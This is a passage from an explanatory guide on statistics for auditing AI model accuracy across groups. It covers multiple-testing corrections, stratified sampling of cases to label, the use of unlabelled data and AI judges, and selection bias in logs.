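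An audit of many groups needs even more data. With 32 independent tests and no real gaps, there is an 81% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. Bissoto and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 32 groups, keeping the same margin of error then takes about 2.6 times as many cases. A test that finds no gap in a small sample doesn't show that the groups are equal. Herlihy and colleagues drew this lesson from their diabetes data, where the intervals for missed readmissions were too wide to support a conclusion.

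### Choosing which cases to label

Sometimes the recordings already exist, but labelling them with the correct answers is expensive. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, recommend predicting how likely the model is to be right on each case, sorting the cases into layers by that prediction, and labelling a random sample from each layer. The auditor knows every case's chance of selection, so the inverse-probability weights are exact for the cases in the pool.

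In tests on image classifiers, this *stratified sampling* was about 10 times as efficient as simple random sampling on one dataset, about 5 times on another, and no better on a third. Fogliato and colleagues found that it works best when the predictions are accurate, so a weak predictor helps little. Among the town's older people, 500 random cases give a margin of 3.9 points, and taking 250 from frequent technology users and 250 from infrequent users reduces it only to 3.8. Stratification would still guarantee enough infrequent users to report their accuracy separately.

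A test meant to report group accuracy should sample each demographic group separately, with a minimum number of cases from each. Otherwise, a design that is efficient for estimating overall accuracy may include almost no cases from a small group.

### What unlabelled cases can add

An auditor can also use cases that have not been labelled with the correct answer. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this when several classifiers have scored the same cases. The method learns which combinations of scores are typical of each true label, uses this to estimate the probability of each label for an unlabelled case, and measures every classifier against those estimates.

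With 20 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the average error across tasks and measures was 5.1 times lower than with the 20 labelled cases alone. The estimates of accuracy were within 1.5 points of the truth on average. With 100 labelled cases the advantage shrank to 1.6 times. The researchers also estimated performance for groups of hospital patients, where the method cut the error by a factor of 2.4 for age groups, 2.6 for racial groups and 5.3 for the sexes. (Shanmugam and colleagues use "effective sample size" for the number of labelled cases that would match their method, which is a different quantity from Kish's.)

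For dictation, an auditor could ask another AI model to judge 10,000 unlabelled transcripts and have people check a random 500. If the judge's overall accuracy estimate is 84%, but it overstates accuracy by 4 points on the checked transcripts, the corrected estimate is 80%. This calculation resembles the doubly robust estimator, and a good judge makes it more precise. But in the benchmark study by Kawano and colleagues, a simple correction of this kind raised the typical error from 8.2 to 10.6 points when the predictions were weak. A version that adjusted how much it relied on the predictions avoided this problem.

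These methods assume that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same population, as Shanmugam and colleagues acknowledge. Unlabelled logs satisfy that assumption only for people in the logs. In the earlier drop-out example, a million unlabelled recordings from the people who stayed would bring the estimate closer to 82.5%, although the true figure is 70%.

Kawano and colleagues demonstrated the problem with 68,371 chatbot responses that users had rated. They drew samples in which rejected responses were about twice as likely to appear, then analysed the samples as if they were random. Larger samples did not remove the bias, and the 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. Adding predictions for the unsampled responses does not solve this either, because the analyst corrects them using the same distorted sample.

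Unlabelled logs can help an auditor account for recordings that were collected but never labelled. If transcribers skipped unclear recordings, for example, the auditor can find them in the logs and either estimate accuracy on them or label some. The logs contain no recordings of people who never used the system, so the auditor needs a follow-up sample of them, like the one for people without phones.
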